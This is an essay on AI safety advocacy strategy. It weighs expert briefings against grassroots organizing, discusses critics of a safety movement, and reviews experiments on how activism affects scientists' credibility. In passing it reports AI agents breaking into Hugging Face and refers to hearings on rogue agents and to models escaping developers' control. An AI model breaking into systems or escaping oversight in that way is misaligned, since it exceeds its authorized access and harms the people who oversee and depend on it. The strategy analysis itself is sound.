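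Forsberg's case alone shows that an expert can start a mass movement, and the atomic scientists' case shows that experts can change a law without organizing a large membership themselves. These four cases can't show how often either happens, because people remember the campaigns for their size or consequences, and failures usually leave fewer records. For example, Meyer mentions a recent protest against a nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee that got little attention, even though a big film about Robert Oppenheimer had just come out.

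Suppose that experts have tried to start 50 mass movements since 1945, that five succeeded, and that experienced organizers ran all five. Someone who read only those five histories would conclude that experienced organizers are the secret. But suppose experienced organizers also ran 40 of the 45 failures. Campaigns with such organizers then succeeded 5 times out of 45, or 11% of the time. The other five campaigns all failed, but at an 11% success rate, five campaigns in a row would all fail more than half the time:

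(1 − 5/45)⁵ = 0.55.

The record would not show that the organizers made any difference.

A better study would choose its cases before knowing how they turned out. A researcher could list every public appeal since 1945 in which a large group of scientists asked governments to restrict a technology. Most of these appeals are probably forgotten now. For each one, the researcher could record who organized around it and what had changed ten years later.

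## Does comparative advantage favor elite-facing work?

Even if experts can start a mass movement, as Forsberg did, they may do more good in another job. Many people in AI safety think this is true of their community. Its members know how AI models work and fail, and some have friends who build the models. Officials who want to understand the danger have few other people to ask, but many people outside the community can do organizing work such as running a phone bank.

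A Senate hearing on rogue AI agents in the fall of 2026 showed how valuable this standing can be. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, the witnesses included the heads of METR and Apollo Research, two groups that test AI models for dangerous behavior. He quotes a viewer who thought most of the senators clearly understood recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. One senator asked whether Congress should just make it illegal. An experienced union organizer could have brought a crowd to the hearing but could not have told the senators about the test results.

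Comparative advantage strengthens the argument for elite-facing work because it applies even to experts who would organize well. Suppose that in a month a researcher can either give four useful briefings or train six local leaders, while an organizer can either give one useful briefing or train five leaders.

| | Briefings in a month | Leaders in a month | Cost of training one leader |
|---|---|---|---|
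| Researcher | 4 | 6 | 4 ÷ 6 = 2/3 of a briefing |
| Organizer | 1 | 5 | 1 ÷ 5 = 1/5 of a briefing |

The researcher is better at both jobs, but she gives up more than three times as many briefings for each leader she trains as the other person does. If she does the briefings and the other person trains leaders, they produce four briefings and five leaders. If they swap jobs, they gain one leader and lose three briefings.

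Sharing both jobs equally is wasteful too. If the organizer and the researcher each spent a month on each job, together they would give five briefings and train 11 leaders. If the organizer instead only trained leaders and the researcher trained one, they would still train 11 in the same two months, and the researcher would have time for more than seven briefings.

### How much organizing is enough?

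The example shows who should do which job, but not how much of each the campaign needs. Let v be the value of one leader, measured in briefings. A month of training by the researcher is worth 6v and a month of her briefings is worth 4, so she should train leaders if

6v > 4, or v > 2/3.

The organizer should train leaders if 5v > 1, that is, if v > 1/5. The division of labor in the table is therefore right only if v is between 1/5 and 2/3. If a leader is worth as much as a briefing (v = 1), both should organize.

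Leaders may be very valuable now because the community has so few. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that almost no major AI safety organization has worked on coalitions or activism. When its author last checked, a little over 1,000 people had committed to MIRI's march on Washington, fewer than the author thought worked in AI safety. This shows how little the community has tried mass organizing, though an activity can be neglected and still not be worth doing.

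Each additional briefing may also be worth less than the one before. In a week, the researcher can give one briefing or train one and a half leaders. If each leader is worth 0.4 of a first briefing, a week of training is worth 0.6 of one, so she should give the first briefing. But if a second briefing to the same office is worth only 0.5 of the first, she should spend the next week training leaders.

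She can leave organizing to others only if others are willing to do it. The shortage of willing organizers was serious when PauseAI's volunteers were nearly alone, and it is less serious now that people like Warnow have joined. But in a town with two worried engineers and no organizer, the engineers still have to do the organizing themselves.

Briefings and organizing may also make each other more effective. PauseAI's fundraising post, *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement* (da Rui and Fournes, 2026), describes a hypothetical member of the European Parliament who hears an excellent briefing, more or less believes it, and does nothing because no voter has ever written to her about AI. In the extreme case, a campaign's effect would be the number of briefings multiplied by the number of leaders. A researcher working alone who spent her month giving four briefings would then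 achieve nothing, because she would have no leaders. She would do best to split the month between the two, producing two briefings and three leaders for a score of 6.

But if the organizer trains five leaders, the researcher can score 4 × 5 = 20 by only giving briefings, and no other use of her month would raise that by even 1%. So if the two jobs depend on each other, somebody has to organize, but it still doesn't have to be the researcher.

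Da Rui and Fournes want a similar division of labor, which they borrow from Bill Moyer, a movement strategist who thought movements stall when one of four roles is missing. In their version, PauseAI organizes the voters and leaves most briefings to groups such as ControlAI. In the comments, a safety researcher who wanted PauseAI to talk more about extinction admitted that they don't mix well with most people and planned to stick to research. A volunteer in Australia replied that PauseAI's meetings with politicians could not work without such research to cite.

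The table compares uses of people's own time, but a donor chooses whose time to fund. Suppose a month's pay is $15,000 for the researcher and $9,000 for the organizer. For $45,000, a donor can fund three months of the researcher's work, which produces 12 briefings, or five months of the organizer's, which produces 25 leaders. If a leader is worth 0.6 of a briefing, the 25 leaders are worth 15 briefings, so the donor should pay the organizer. At that same value, the researcher is right to keep briefing, since six leaders would be worth only 3.6 briefings. People who think they should stay out of organizing themselves can therefore still have good reason to fund it, though the community's donors have given it little so far.

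### Leicht's case against a movement

Anton Leicht's objection goes further. In *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025), he argues that a broad AI safety movement would do harm even if somebody else built it.

He first argues that a mass movement has trouble updating its demands. Useful AI policy changes as the technology does, and a movement built around a pause at the level of GPT-4, or around a fixed limit on training computation, would now have an unworkable demand. A small group of experts can drop an outdated demand quickly, but people who joined a movement because of that demand may feel betrayed when their leaders change it. He cites the campaign to take Britain out of the European Union, which united very different people behind one policy. Its supporters did not carry UKIP, the party behind it, to success on other issues.

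Britain is now a poor example for his argument. Nigel Farage, UKIP's former leader, won about 14% of the national vote in 2024 with a new party, slightly more than UKIP's best result. Many of Farage's voters followed him to other issues, but a movement that expands its goals this way may be no better for AI safety.

Da Rui and Fournes answer that a movement needs one clear demand and cannot rally around "a carefully hedged portfolio of policy options". They describe a pause as a means to an end and say they would back a better means if one appeared. Such a switch would be harder for thousands of members to accept than for leaders to promise. But the demand "don't build superintelligence until we can control it" will not go out of date the way a limit on computation does. Leicht's objection, though strong against a movement with detailed demands, is weaker against one that leaves the details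 to policy groups.

He also worries that nobody can see whether AI safety work is succeeding. Road safety campaigners can count deaths, and if seat belts do not reduce them enough, everyone can see why the campaign should move on to speed limits. There is no comparable measure for extinction risk, and even an apparent victory, such as companies keeping their most advanced models for internal use, could make things worse.

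National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* reports that House Democratic committee leaders asked five AI companies to tell Congress about safety incidents within 48 hours of detecting them, which may produce a partial count. The count would probably rise at first because companies were reporting more, and it would miss any system that hid its behavior well. Still, a campaigner could use it to argue for changing course. The lack of a measure does not seem to stop people from joining a movement, since the nuclear freeze drew a million marchers although nobody could see the risk of nuclear war fall.

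Leicht also expects politicians to satisfy a vague movement with irrelevant laws. The House did something similar when it endorsed a nuclear freeze and then funded a new missile. Leicht further expects more popular causes to take over such a movement, a problem AI safety groups already face as junior partners in their coalitions. Felix De Simone of PauseAI US told Transformer that his group welcomes people with any worry about AI, as long as they agree with its proposed solutions. That condition does more to protect the group's demands than its reasons for making them.

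A commenter on PauseAI's post passed on a darker version from a group chat, in which AI companies might form a sham body to regulate themselves, get it written into a treaty, and use it to stop everyone else's research. The comparison was with the Interstate Commerce Commission, which Congress created to restrain the railroads but which may have helped them suppress competition. The commenter still supported campaigning for a halt. A PauseAI director in Australia replied that a volunteer had proposed ethical investment guidelines that would rate companies on catastrophic risk. When the director raised the idea with other chapters, someone with experience in climate campaigns warned within minutes that companies could abuse the guidelines, as they had abused green labels. But keeping a bad idea out of a treaty is much harder than spotting it in an internal discussion.

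The claim that populist bills will leave out safety is partly wrong. In the comments on *Contra Leicht on AI pauses*, a LessWrong post about a later Leicht essay, one commenter expected such a bill to lack export controls. Another checked the data center bill from Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez, which would ban exports of advanced AI chips to countries without laws to protect humanity from existential risks. But the bill does not say what would make AI safe, so the clause may mean little in practice.

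Professional groups can also find it hard to break with their allies. Leicht gives an example in his 2026 essay on the coming wave of safety money. Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, had drafted a bill that would make the strictest state rules on frontier AI into federal law and strengthen the government's AI testing center. In exchange, it would override many state AI laws. Prominent safety groups rejected the bill, and one of them, Americans for Responsible Innovation, ran ads against Trahan. The ads did not discuss what the bill would do for safety, and one ended with pictures of a vigil for dead children.

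Leicht thinks these groups were tied to the unions, child safety groups and populists who had helped them defeat a moratorium on state AI laws in 2025, and that those allies would never trade away state laws for narrow safety rules. He concedes that the bill would probably have failed anyway, and that the groups' strategy of waiting for a better deal was not unreasonable. But these were Washington organizations with paid staff, and they had the same trouble changing course that he had predicted for a mass movement.

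The defeat of the moratorium is also his main evidence about astroturf. Ninety-nine senators voted to drop it, and he thinks they did so because the public opposition looked genuine. In his view, a senator who hears from 5,000 people cares less about their votes than about how many others feel the same way. If she learns that a donor recruited the 5,000, she can no longer infer much from them about what other people think.

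Critics accused the new groups of astroturfing in 2026, but politicians still became more interested in AI. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters said AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centers, and election results are hard to dismiss as astroturfing. Leicht wrote in 2025 that general support was probably not what AI safety lacked. He could reply that these votes prove him right, since the public turned against AI companies without much help from safety groups.

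He was probably right about support, but it has not been enough. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, another Effective Altruism Forum post, reports that 89% of British people want an independent AI regulator with real enforcement powers, while the government's AI bill has stalled. Someone has to turn such opinions into a reason for a minister to act, and PauseAI wants to do that.

Leicht's last objection is that a movement's worst moments will make safety experts lose credibility, especially if the same donors fund the movement and the experts. He accepts that radical groups can help moderate ones when people see them as clearly separate, but doubts that this would happen in AI safety. A French safety researcher gave an example of separate groups helping each other. PauseAI's French chapter publicly rebutted the claims of Luc Julia, a well-known skeptic of AI risk, and the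 researcher thought research groups like his own would have found that difficult.

Leicht would still welcome popular pressure from many small groups that each speak for one constituency on one issue, such as artists on copyright or workers on jobs. His model is Encode, a youth organization that has worked on laws against sexual images of children. This approach looks more like McAlevey's organizing than a march of AI researchers does, and it would need leaders from those constituencies. But if AI safety donors secretly funded the groups, a hostile newsletter could still expose them all.

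In his 2026 essay, Leicht wants donors to fund a wider range of groups, partly so that their money can reach candidates in both parties. He also wants to help presidential candidates find ways to talk about safety before the 2028 primaries. This is mostly advice about elite-facing work, but his reason for it, that no single organization can make every political bet, also supports funding some organizing.

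### What 80,000 Hours recommends

80,000 Hours, a career advice nonprofit with roots in effective altruism, gave different advice in late 2026 to people who could change jobs and people who could not. In *We need you — yes, you — to pivot to work on AI safety*, Rodriguez asked the first group to apply for several jobs before Christmas. She repeated three priorities from Claire Zabel of Coefficient Giving: influencing AI companies, influencing policy that can move very fast, and doing safety research that pays off quickly. Rodriguez disclosed that Coefficient Giving is one of the biggest funders of 80,000 Hours, her employer.

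The urgency comes from Rodriguez's belief that 2027 may be the last year in which most people can make a difference. If switching jobs takes three months, someone with a year left has nine months of useful work, and would lose a ninth of that by waiting another month. Such a short timeline also weakens the case for organizing. A local leader who needs a year to build a team would finish too late, as would Humans in Control, which is working toward executive action in 2029. Someone who expects superintelligence next year has good reason to brief officials who can act now, but someone who expects it in ten years should value training leaders much more. Some of the disagreement about movements may be about how much time is left.

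However, short timelines do not rule out organizing altogether. Da Rui and Fournes argue that a movement can use a sudden crisis only if it exists before the crisis starts, as PauseAI's chapters did when Jacob Coxon resigned.

80,000 Hours also suggested that people who can't switch jobs tell friends and colleagues what worries them, post their views online, and write to, call and visit their elected representatives. Large majorities already think AI is advancing dangerously fast, but few people treat it as one of their most important issues, and politicians notice this. According to 80,000 Hours, AI professionals can't fix this on their own because there are too few of them and they can't show what ordinary people think.

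It cites surveys in which over 90% of congressional staff said that a visit or a personalized email from a constituent would help sway an undecided member. Staff may overstate how open their bosses are to persuasion, and nobody checked how members voted. The advice also says that form letters count for much less. So a supporter who spends a minute on PauseAI's email tool probably has less effect than one who spends a morning at her representative's office.

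A person can do all three of these without joining a group, which makes them easy to recommend to thousands of readers but also means that they train nobody to lead. An organizer would ask the woman who visited her representative to bring three neighbors next time.

80,000 Hours' career review *AI safety advocacy* casts some doubt on whether researchers should be the ones talking to officials. It says the field has attracted analytical people who drift toward research, while advocates need warmth, thick skin and a sense of what their audience wants. One expert told the reviewers, "I'd rather you meet 50 people in DC than write 50 pages." In a survey the review reports, AI safety leaders called advocacy the most under-resourced part of the field relative to its importance. The review counts both lobbying and grassroots organizing as advocacy, so the survey doesn't show which of them needs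 people more.

The review also warns that one badly run meeting can make it harder for other groups to get into the same office. The researcher in the table gives four useful briefings a month, but a real researcher might give bad ones. Her comparative advantage could be running the tests that a former congressional staffer then explains.

### What elite-facing work has won

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, is probably the best recent example of successful elite-facing work. State senator Scott Wiener first introduced a stronger bill, SB 1047, which would have required safety testing before release and made companies liable for certain harms. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024 and set up a panel, which recommended transparency and whistleblower protections. Wiener and his allies, including Encode and the Secure AI Project, based a new bill on those recommendations. They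 limited it to the largest companies and dropped a requirement for outside audits, and Newsom signed it. According to 80,000 Hours, advocates played a crucial role, though it admits that credit is hard to assign in politics. New York has since passed a similar law.

Another success needed legal skill. When OpenAI wanted to turn from a nonprofit into a for-profit company, Encode filed a court brief and the group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology helped organize an open letter. The attorneys general of California and Delaware then required several safeguards. A march could have drawn attention to the plan but could not have produced the brief. Rodriguez adds that Anthropic and OpenAI have begun letting independent evaluators see more of what they do.

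The record in Congress is much worse. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. One would have required developers of advanced AI to report incidents and submit to outside audits. The same week, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) said the chance to act before the midterm elections was essentially gone. Two weeks later, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that senators might not even manage to introduce a joint bill before the midterms.

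They stalled at a time when safety experts had better access to Congress than ever. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, used to struggle to get lawmakers' attention. In a magazine interview that Mowshowitz quotes, Soares described a meeting with one representative that grew until about six members had come through, asking questions such as how much time was left. His arguments had not changed much, but the public was alarmed after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and Coxon's resignation was widely reported. That alarm got him the meetings, which he could make use of because of his expertise.

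*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Yudkowsky and Soares wrote for a general audience, convinced Representative Greg Casar of the danger. He and Sanders later introduced the bill to ban superintelligence. Leicht had advised policy groups not to take advantage of the book's publicity. In this case, writing for the public reached an official whom the community might otherwise have tried for months to meet.

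The November elections changed whom the experts need to persuade. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) puts the Democrats at 56 seats in the Senate and at least 259 in the House. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so a safety bill would need at least four Republicans. Overriding a veto by President Trump would take 67 senators and 290 representatives if every member voted, so supporters would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and up to 31 in the House. Democrats are also likely to disagree among themselves about licensing, liability and taxes, according to National Law Review.

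Expert briefings may be the best way to reach some of those Republicans, because the community has few conservative members who could organize their voters. Senator Hawley took an active part in the hearing on rogue AI. But a Republican who agrees with the experts may still vote with his party if his constituents wouldn't notice, and a Republican organizer like Kremer could do more than another briefing to get them to notice.

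AI companies brief officials too. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft that Anthropic shared with members of Congress. It would require safety tests, incident reports and regular reviews by outside evaluators. The government could block a model only if officials could foresee it soon causing a disaster that killed or badly hurt more than 50 people or caused losses above $1 billion. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would also have to convince a federal judge. The bill would override some state laws on the same subjects.

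A safety researcher may think some of these rules are good and others much too weak, and she can explain why to a senator's staff. But Anthropic can send people who know the technology at least as well, and it can afford to send them every week. So although the researcher has a comparative advantage over the organizer at briefing officials, she may still lose the argument to a company. The company would find it harder to match an organized group of voters.

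### One member's choice

The community's average is a poor guide to what any one member should do. Suppose nine of its members are like the researcher in the table and the tenth is like the organizer. On average, they can give 3.7 briefings a month or train 5.9 leaders, so training one leader means giving up about 0.63 of a briefing. If a leader is worth half a briefing, the average member should give briefings. But if the tenth member does so, the community gains one briefing and loses five leaders, who are worth two and a half briefings.

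Real members differ more than this. Rodriguez mentions Anca Florescu, who had run operations at a growing education company for about 15 years and had no background in AI. Someone with that history might be better at running a network of local chapters than at either of the jobs in the table. An engineer with free weekends and no contacts in government could go to a few chapter meetings, try to bring two people with him, and see whether they come back.

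## Does activism cost experts their credibility?

Many people in AI safety think researchers who brief officials shouldn't also join protests, because officials who see them as activists may stop trusting them as experts. Leicht similarly worries that a movement's worst moments would discredit safety experts. Nobody seems to have tested whether activism makes people trust AI researchers less, but several good experiments have tested this for other scientists, mostly climate scientists.

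John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University ran the best-known experiment on this question in 2014 and published it in 2017. One of them described it in The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust?* They showed more than 1,200 American adults a biography of an invented climate scientist, Dr. Dave Wilson, and one Facebook post by him. According to Eos' *Scientist credibility unhurt by climate advocacy, study suggests*, the posts covered six levels of advocacy, from reporting a finding to calling for a particular policy.

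ScienceBlog's *Public may be more accepting of advocacy by climate scientists* reported that in five of the six cases, the post did not harm Wilson's credibility or that of his colleagues. Wilson lost credibility only when he called for more nuclear power plants. Calling for limits on carbon dioxide from power plants did not hurt his credibility, so people probably objected to nuclear power more than to a scientist advocating a policy.

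But a Facebook post is a mild form of advocacy. Simon Donner, a climate scientist quoted in *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017), welcomed the findings but warned scientists not to treat them as a "green light" to say or do anything they liked.

### A journal endorses a candidate

Donner had argued earlier that scientists risk more of their reputation the more their public statements depend on their own values. Endorsing a politician is close to the risky end of that scale. *Nature*, a leading scientific journal, endorsed Joe Biden for president in 2020.

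Zhang (2023), in *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, tested how people reacted to Nature's endorsement. In the summer of 2021, half of 4,260 American adults read a summary of the endorsement, and the other half read about the journal's new visual design. Zhang then compared the answers of the 3,885 who preferred either Biden or Trump.

Among Trump supporters, reading about the endorsement lowered trust in *Nature*'s knowledge by 0.85 standard deviations and trust in its impartiality by 0.63. A standard deviation measures how much people's answers vary, and psychologists usually call a difference of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The loss of trust also changed what people chose to read. When Zhang offered articles on how well vaccines worked against new COVID-19 variants, 37% of the Trump supporters who had read about the visual design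 asked for *Nature*'s, compared with about 23% of those who had read about the endorsement.

The endorsement made Biden supporters trust *Nature* only slightly more, and there was little sign that it changed anyone's opinion of the candidates. Trump supporters who had thought an endorsement very unlikely lost two to three times as much trust as those who were already sure that *Nature* had made one. A research group that both parties consider neutral may therefore lose more trust from an endorsement than one that everybody already considers political.

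A safety bill would need some Republican votes in the Senate, so AI safety researchers have a good reason not to endorse candidates. But Zhang's result is weak evidence against joining a march for a pause, which people in either party can support. Zhang saw no conflict with Kotcher's result, because recommending a policy is a lower level of advocacy than telling people how to vote. Zhang's experiment measured trust only once, so it doesn't show whether trust in *Nature* would have recovered after a month.

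### Scientists who march or go to jail

In the first experiment in *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism* (Thürmer, Braid and colleagues, 2026), 491 Americans each read about two environmental scientists. One went to rallies, wrote to politicians and called themselves a climate activist. The other gave interviews and wrote for the public as a neutral expert. Participants rated the activist's competence at 5.44 out of 7 and the neutral expert's at 5.65, a difference of 0.15 standard deviations. They also thought the activist was slightly more hypocritical, but agreed with both scientists about equally.

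In the second experiment, 636 people read about one scientist who was arrested for trying to block trains carrying gas or plastic goods, and another who taught and organized lectures. They rated their trust in the arrested scientist's findings at 6.71 out of 10 and in the teacher's at 8.15, a difference of 0.54 standard deviations. The arrest also lowered trust in other scientists in the same field by 0.25.

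These numbers may overstate how much an arrest damages a scientist's credibility. Each participant read about both scientists within a few minutes, which makes the contrast sharper than it would be in real life. The teacher also came across as unusually helpful, answering questions from any student or colleague who asked, so participants' liking for the teacher may explain part of the gap. The arrested scientist still scored well above the middle of the scale.

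Activists are poor judges of how much credibility a scientist loses by being arrested. Self-described activists trusted the arrested scientist's findings 0.78 points less than the teacher's, while other participants trusted them 1.81 points less. A researcher who asks her fellow marchers whether an arrest would hurt her reputation will probably get an answer that underestimates the harm. The loss of trust was also greater among people on the right and people with little trust in science, who are often the ones a campaign still has to persuade.

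*Out of the labs and into the streets* (Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron, 2025) reports a more reassuring result from a study of 2,856 Americans. Each participant read one news story about a protest against offshore oil drilling, either a legal march or a blockade that ended in arrests. Some versions mentioned no scientist. In others, an environmental scientist named Alex Fraser either endorsed the protest or took part in it.

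Participants trusted environmental scientists in general about equally whichever story they read. The researchers calculated that the answers were 38 times more likely if Fraser's involvement had no effect on this trust than if it had one. The evidence about Fraser's own credibility was much weaker, at less than two to one, and came only from comparing joining a protest with endorsing one. Somebody who endorses a blockade has already taken a side, so the comparison can't show how much credibility Fraser would have lost by taking a side at all. Many readers may also not have noticed him, since only 29% of those who read about him mentioned a scientist's involvement when describing the story.

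The two studies suggest that joining a legal march does little harm to an expert's credibility with the general public and that an arrest does more. Dablander and colleagues also found that Fraser's backing didn't increase opposition to drilling, support for the activists or donations to climate groups. If the same is true of AI researchers, a researcher who joins a march to impress the public would add little to it, though her presence might still encourage her colleagues to come.

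Real marches may affect opinion differently from short news stories about invented ones. Both teams of researchers cite surveys taken just before and after the 2017 March for Science, which showed that liberals' attitudes toward scientists became more positive and conservatives' became more negative. In another survey that Thürmer and colleagues cite, 67% of Democrats but only 35% of Republicans wanted scientists to take an active part in policy debates.

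AI researchers might lose less credibility than climate scientists, because American parties have fought over the climate for decades and are less clearly divided over AI. Dablander and colleagues cite research in other countries which found that activism sometimes raised scientists' credibility and did not lower it in any country. Thürmer and colleagues describe a less encouraging experiment with opinion articles by climate scientists. The scientists gained credibility when they suggested education campaigns, but not when they recommended regulation, which is most of what AI safety campaigners want.

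### Radicals and their moderate allies

A researcher who never protests could still lose credibility because of what protesters do. Radicals might make a whole movement look unreasonable, or make its moderates look sensible by comparison. Scholars call either result a radical flank effect.

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) tested this in two experiments. In the first, 1,116 Americans read about an animal rights group. Some read that it held peaceful marches, and others that it blocked traffic and poured animal blood on meat trucks. Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate group. Support for the moderates averaged 5.25 out of 7 among people who had read about the blood and 5.01 among the rest.

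The second experiment had 1,656 participants and used climate groups, including radicals who damaged property and threw stones at oil company employees' cars. Support for the moderates averaged 73 out of 100 after the stone-throwing and 69 after peaceful marches. The gain was small in both experiments, at about 0.14 standard deviations. In the first experiment, the radicals' tactics lost them about four times as much support as the moderates gained.

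The researchers also varied what the radicals demanded, for example an end to fossil fuels within a year instead of a gradual phaseout. Radical demands by themselves did not reliably help the moderates. This counts against Elmore's argument that a serious demand for a pause would make weaker safety rules easier to pass. PauseAI demands more than most policy groups do, but its tactics are peaceful, and in these experiments only extreme tactics made a clear difference. But the participants were rating groups, and a senator choosing between two bills might react differently.

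Ostarek and colleagues looked for the same effect outside the laboratory in *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations* (2024). They surveyed 1,415 people in Britain before and after a campaign by Just Stop Oil, a group known for blocking roads. People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil also became more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a much more moderate group. If there were no real link, a result at least this strong would appear about four times in a thousand.

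That figure measures how unlikely the result is to be an accident, not how large the effect was. The researchers also couldn't randomly choose who heard about Just Stop Oil, so people who started following climate news for some other reason might have learned more about both groups. A reader of *Protest movements*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, had made the broader complaint about earlier surveys of this kind that people who had just heard about a protest might give the answers they thought the interviewer wanted.

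Later studies disagree about how much harm radicals do:

- *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* reports that extreme protests lowered support for climate policies such as a carbon tax, and did nothing for a more moderate group.
- Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) covers studies of 178 Australian students and 511 people in Britain. Extreme tactics turned people against the activists, but there was no evidence that they hurt the wider movement.
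- Vandeweerdt, in *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects*, used a random sample of 100 real British news articles about disruptive protests. The results are preliminary, but participants who read the articles moved mostly in the activists' direction.

The last of these is the most realistic, since most people learn about protests from the news. But its evidence comes from Britain, where both main parties have long supported climate policy, so it may not apply to the United States.

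AI safety already has a small radical flank. Late in 2025, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over a threat that, according to Transformer, reportedly came from a senior member of Stop AI. Both Stop AI and PauseAI condemned violence. The AI industry has the motive and the money to try to convince the public that the radicals and moderates are really one group. Simpson and colleagues warn that if opponents succeed in this, the benefit to moderates could shrink or turn into harm.

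### Officials and company staff

Social Change Lab has done some of the little research on AI protest. Its 2025 report found that most AI safety advocacy was "expert-driven, slow-moving, and disconnected from broader public energy". Cathy Rogers, who co-wrote the report, told Transformer that radicals can raise interest in a cause or tarnish it. She gave Insulate Britain as an example of raising interest. Its roadblocks were unpopular, but Social Change Lab credits them with drawing attention to home insulation, and more moderate groups then used that attention to win changes in policy.

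That judgment is about another movement. Social Change Lab's *How to mobilize people on AI risk* proposes an experiment on messages about AI, which could help organizers write better leaflets but wouldn't test whether senators trust researchers who hand them out. There seem to be no experiments or surveys published in 2025 or 2026 that measure how AI protests affect officials' trust in AI researchers.

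The existing studies are weak evidence of how policymakers judge activist experts, because they mostly measure what members of the public think of a stranger minutes after reading a paragraph about them. A congressional aide may deal with the same researcher for years. The aide can check whether her earlier warnings came true and ask colleagues about her, so a photograph of her at a march might matter less to the aide than to a stranger. But an aide's bad impression would harm her far more than a stranger's, because a single aide can permanently keep her out of an office.

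The damage could also grow or shrink over time. Social Change Lab's *How do different protest tactics and messaging strategies affect attitudes towards animals* found a short-term backlash against disruptive animal rights protests, but the group's later research suggests the backlash fades. Damage to an expert's reputation among officials may fade more slowly, because lobbyists for AI companies would have a reason to keep reminding officials of the protest.

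An average loss of trust can also hide a much larger loss within one group. Suppose a researcher briefs 20 congressional offices, five of them Republican, and two offices stop seeing her after police arrest her at a protest. She has lost 10% of her audience, but if both offices are Republican, which the experiments suggest is more likely, she has lost 40% of her Republican audience.

AI company staff might judge a researcher's activism more or less harshly than the public would. They know the technical arguments and may know the researcher personally, so they have less need to judge her by her politics. But they may also feel that she is attacking them. Experiments on climate scientists don't help much here, because few of the participants were oil company employees, who would be the comparable group.

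The best evidence of how officials respond to activism is a single case. Nate Soares and MIRI have called for a halt to the development of superintelligence and are planning a march on Washington, yet members of Congress crowded into one of his meetings in 2026. Public advocacy evidently didn't make him unwelcome. But nobody knows how many offices turned him down, and he might have had more meetings if he had made a more moderate demand.

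A direct test would be fairly cheap. Researchers could send several hundred legislative aides a short biography of an AI expert that mentions, at random, a legal march, an arrest or neither, and ask whether they would meet the expert. Following the same offices for two years would cost more, but it would also show whether the aides still remembered the march when a bill came up for a vote.

### What separate organizations can protect

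Until someone runs that test, the cautious course for a research group is to leave protest to a different organization. The research group then has no control over the slogans, so an official who hates them has less reason to blame it. Its staff don't have to defend a blockade they had no say in. If Simpson and colleagues are right, moderates may even benefit from radicals, but only when people can tell the two groups apart.

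Separation can't prevent all the damage, because people also judge scientists by what other scientists do. The experiments give a rough idea of how much of the damage spreads from one scientist to others. The losses below are in standard deviations.

| | Loss of trust in the journal or scientist | Loss of trust in other scientists | Share that spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Nature*'s knowledge, among Trump supporters (Zhang) | 0.85 | 0.13 | 15% |
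| *Nature*'s impartiality, among Trump supporters (Zhang) | 0.63 | 0.16 | 25% |
| Findings of an arrested scientist (Thürmer and colleagues) | 0.54 | 0.25 | 46% |

The percentages are only approximate because the questions differed, and Dablander and colleagues found no spread. Still, the percentages suggest that an uninvolved research group would escape at least half of the damage. *Nature* is also so famous that people may think it speaks for science in general, but they are unlikely to think that of a small protest group. PauseAI and several other groups forbid illegal activity, which probably protects researchers as well as the protesters, since an arrest looked much worse than a rally.

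Overlapping staff weaken the protection. Thürmer and colleagues sensibly suggest that scientists who protest should present themselves as private citizens, but a reporter who learns that a marcher is an AI researcher will usually report it, as happened with the MATS fellow in San Francisco. Leaving an organization works better. John Sherman no longer works with the Center for AI Safety, so his podcast is now mostly his own responsibility.

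Shared donors are harder to deal with, because critics can find them without attending a march. The critics who called Humans First astroturf based that charge largely on its founders' jobs and their employer's grants, so separate boards and bank accounts would not have resolved their objection.

Social Change Lab has a similar problem. It lists among its recent funders the Climate Emergency Fund, which has also given money to Just Stop Oil. Rogers and a colleague from Social Change Lab co-wrote the study which found that Just Stop Oil had helped Friends of the Earth. The grant gives someone who dislikes roadblocks an easy excuse to ignore the finding, even though the study was peer-reviewed and the grant doesn't make the finding wrong.

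AI safety research groups will often share donors with protesters, because the field has few large donors. The groups can at least publish their grants and keep donors from dictating their findings. A group that briefs a skeptical senator would also do well to mention the shared donor at the first meeting, before the senator's staff read about it in The Dossier.
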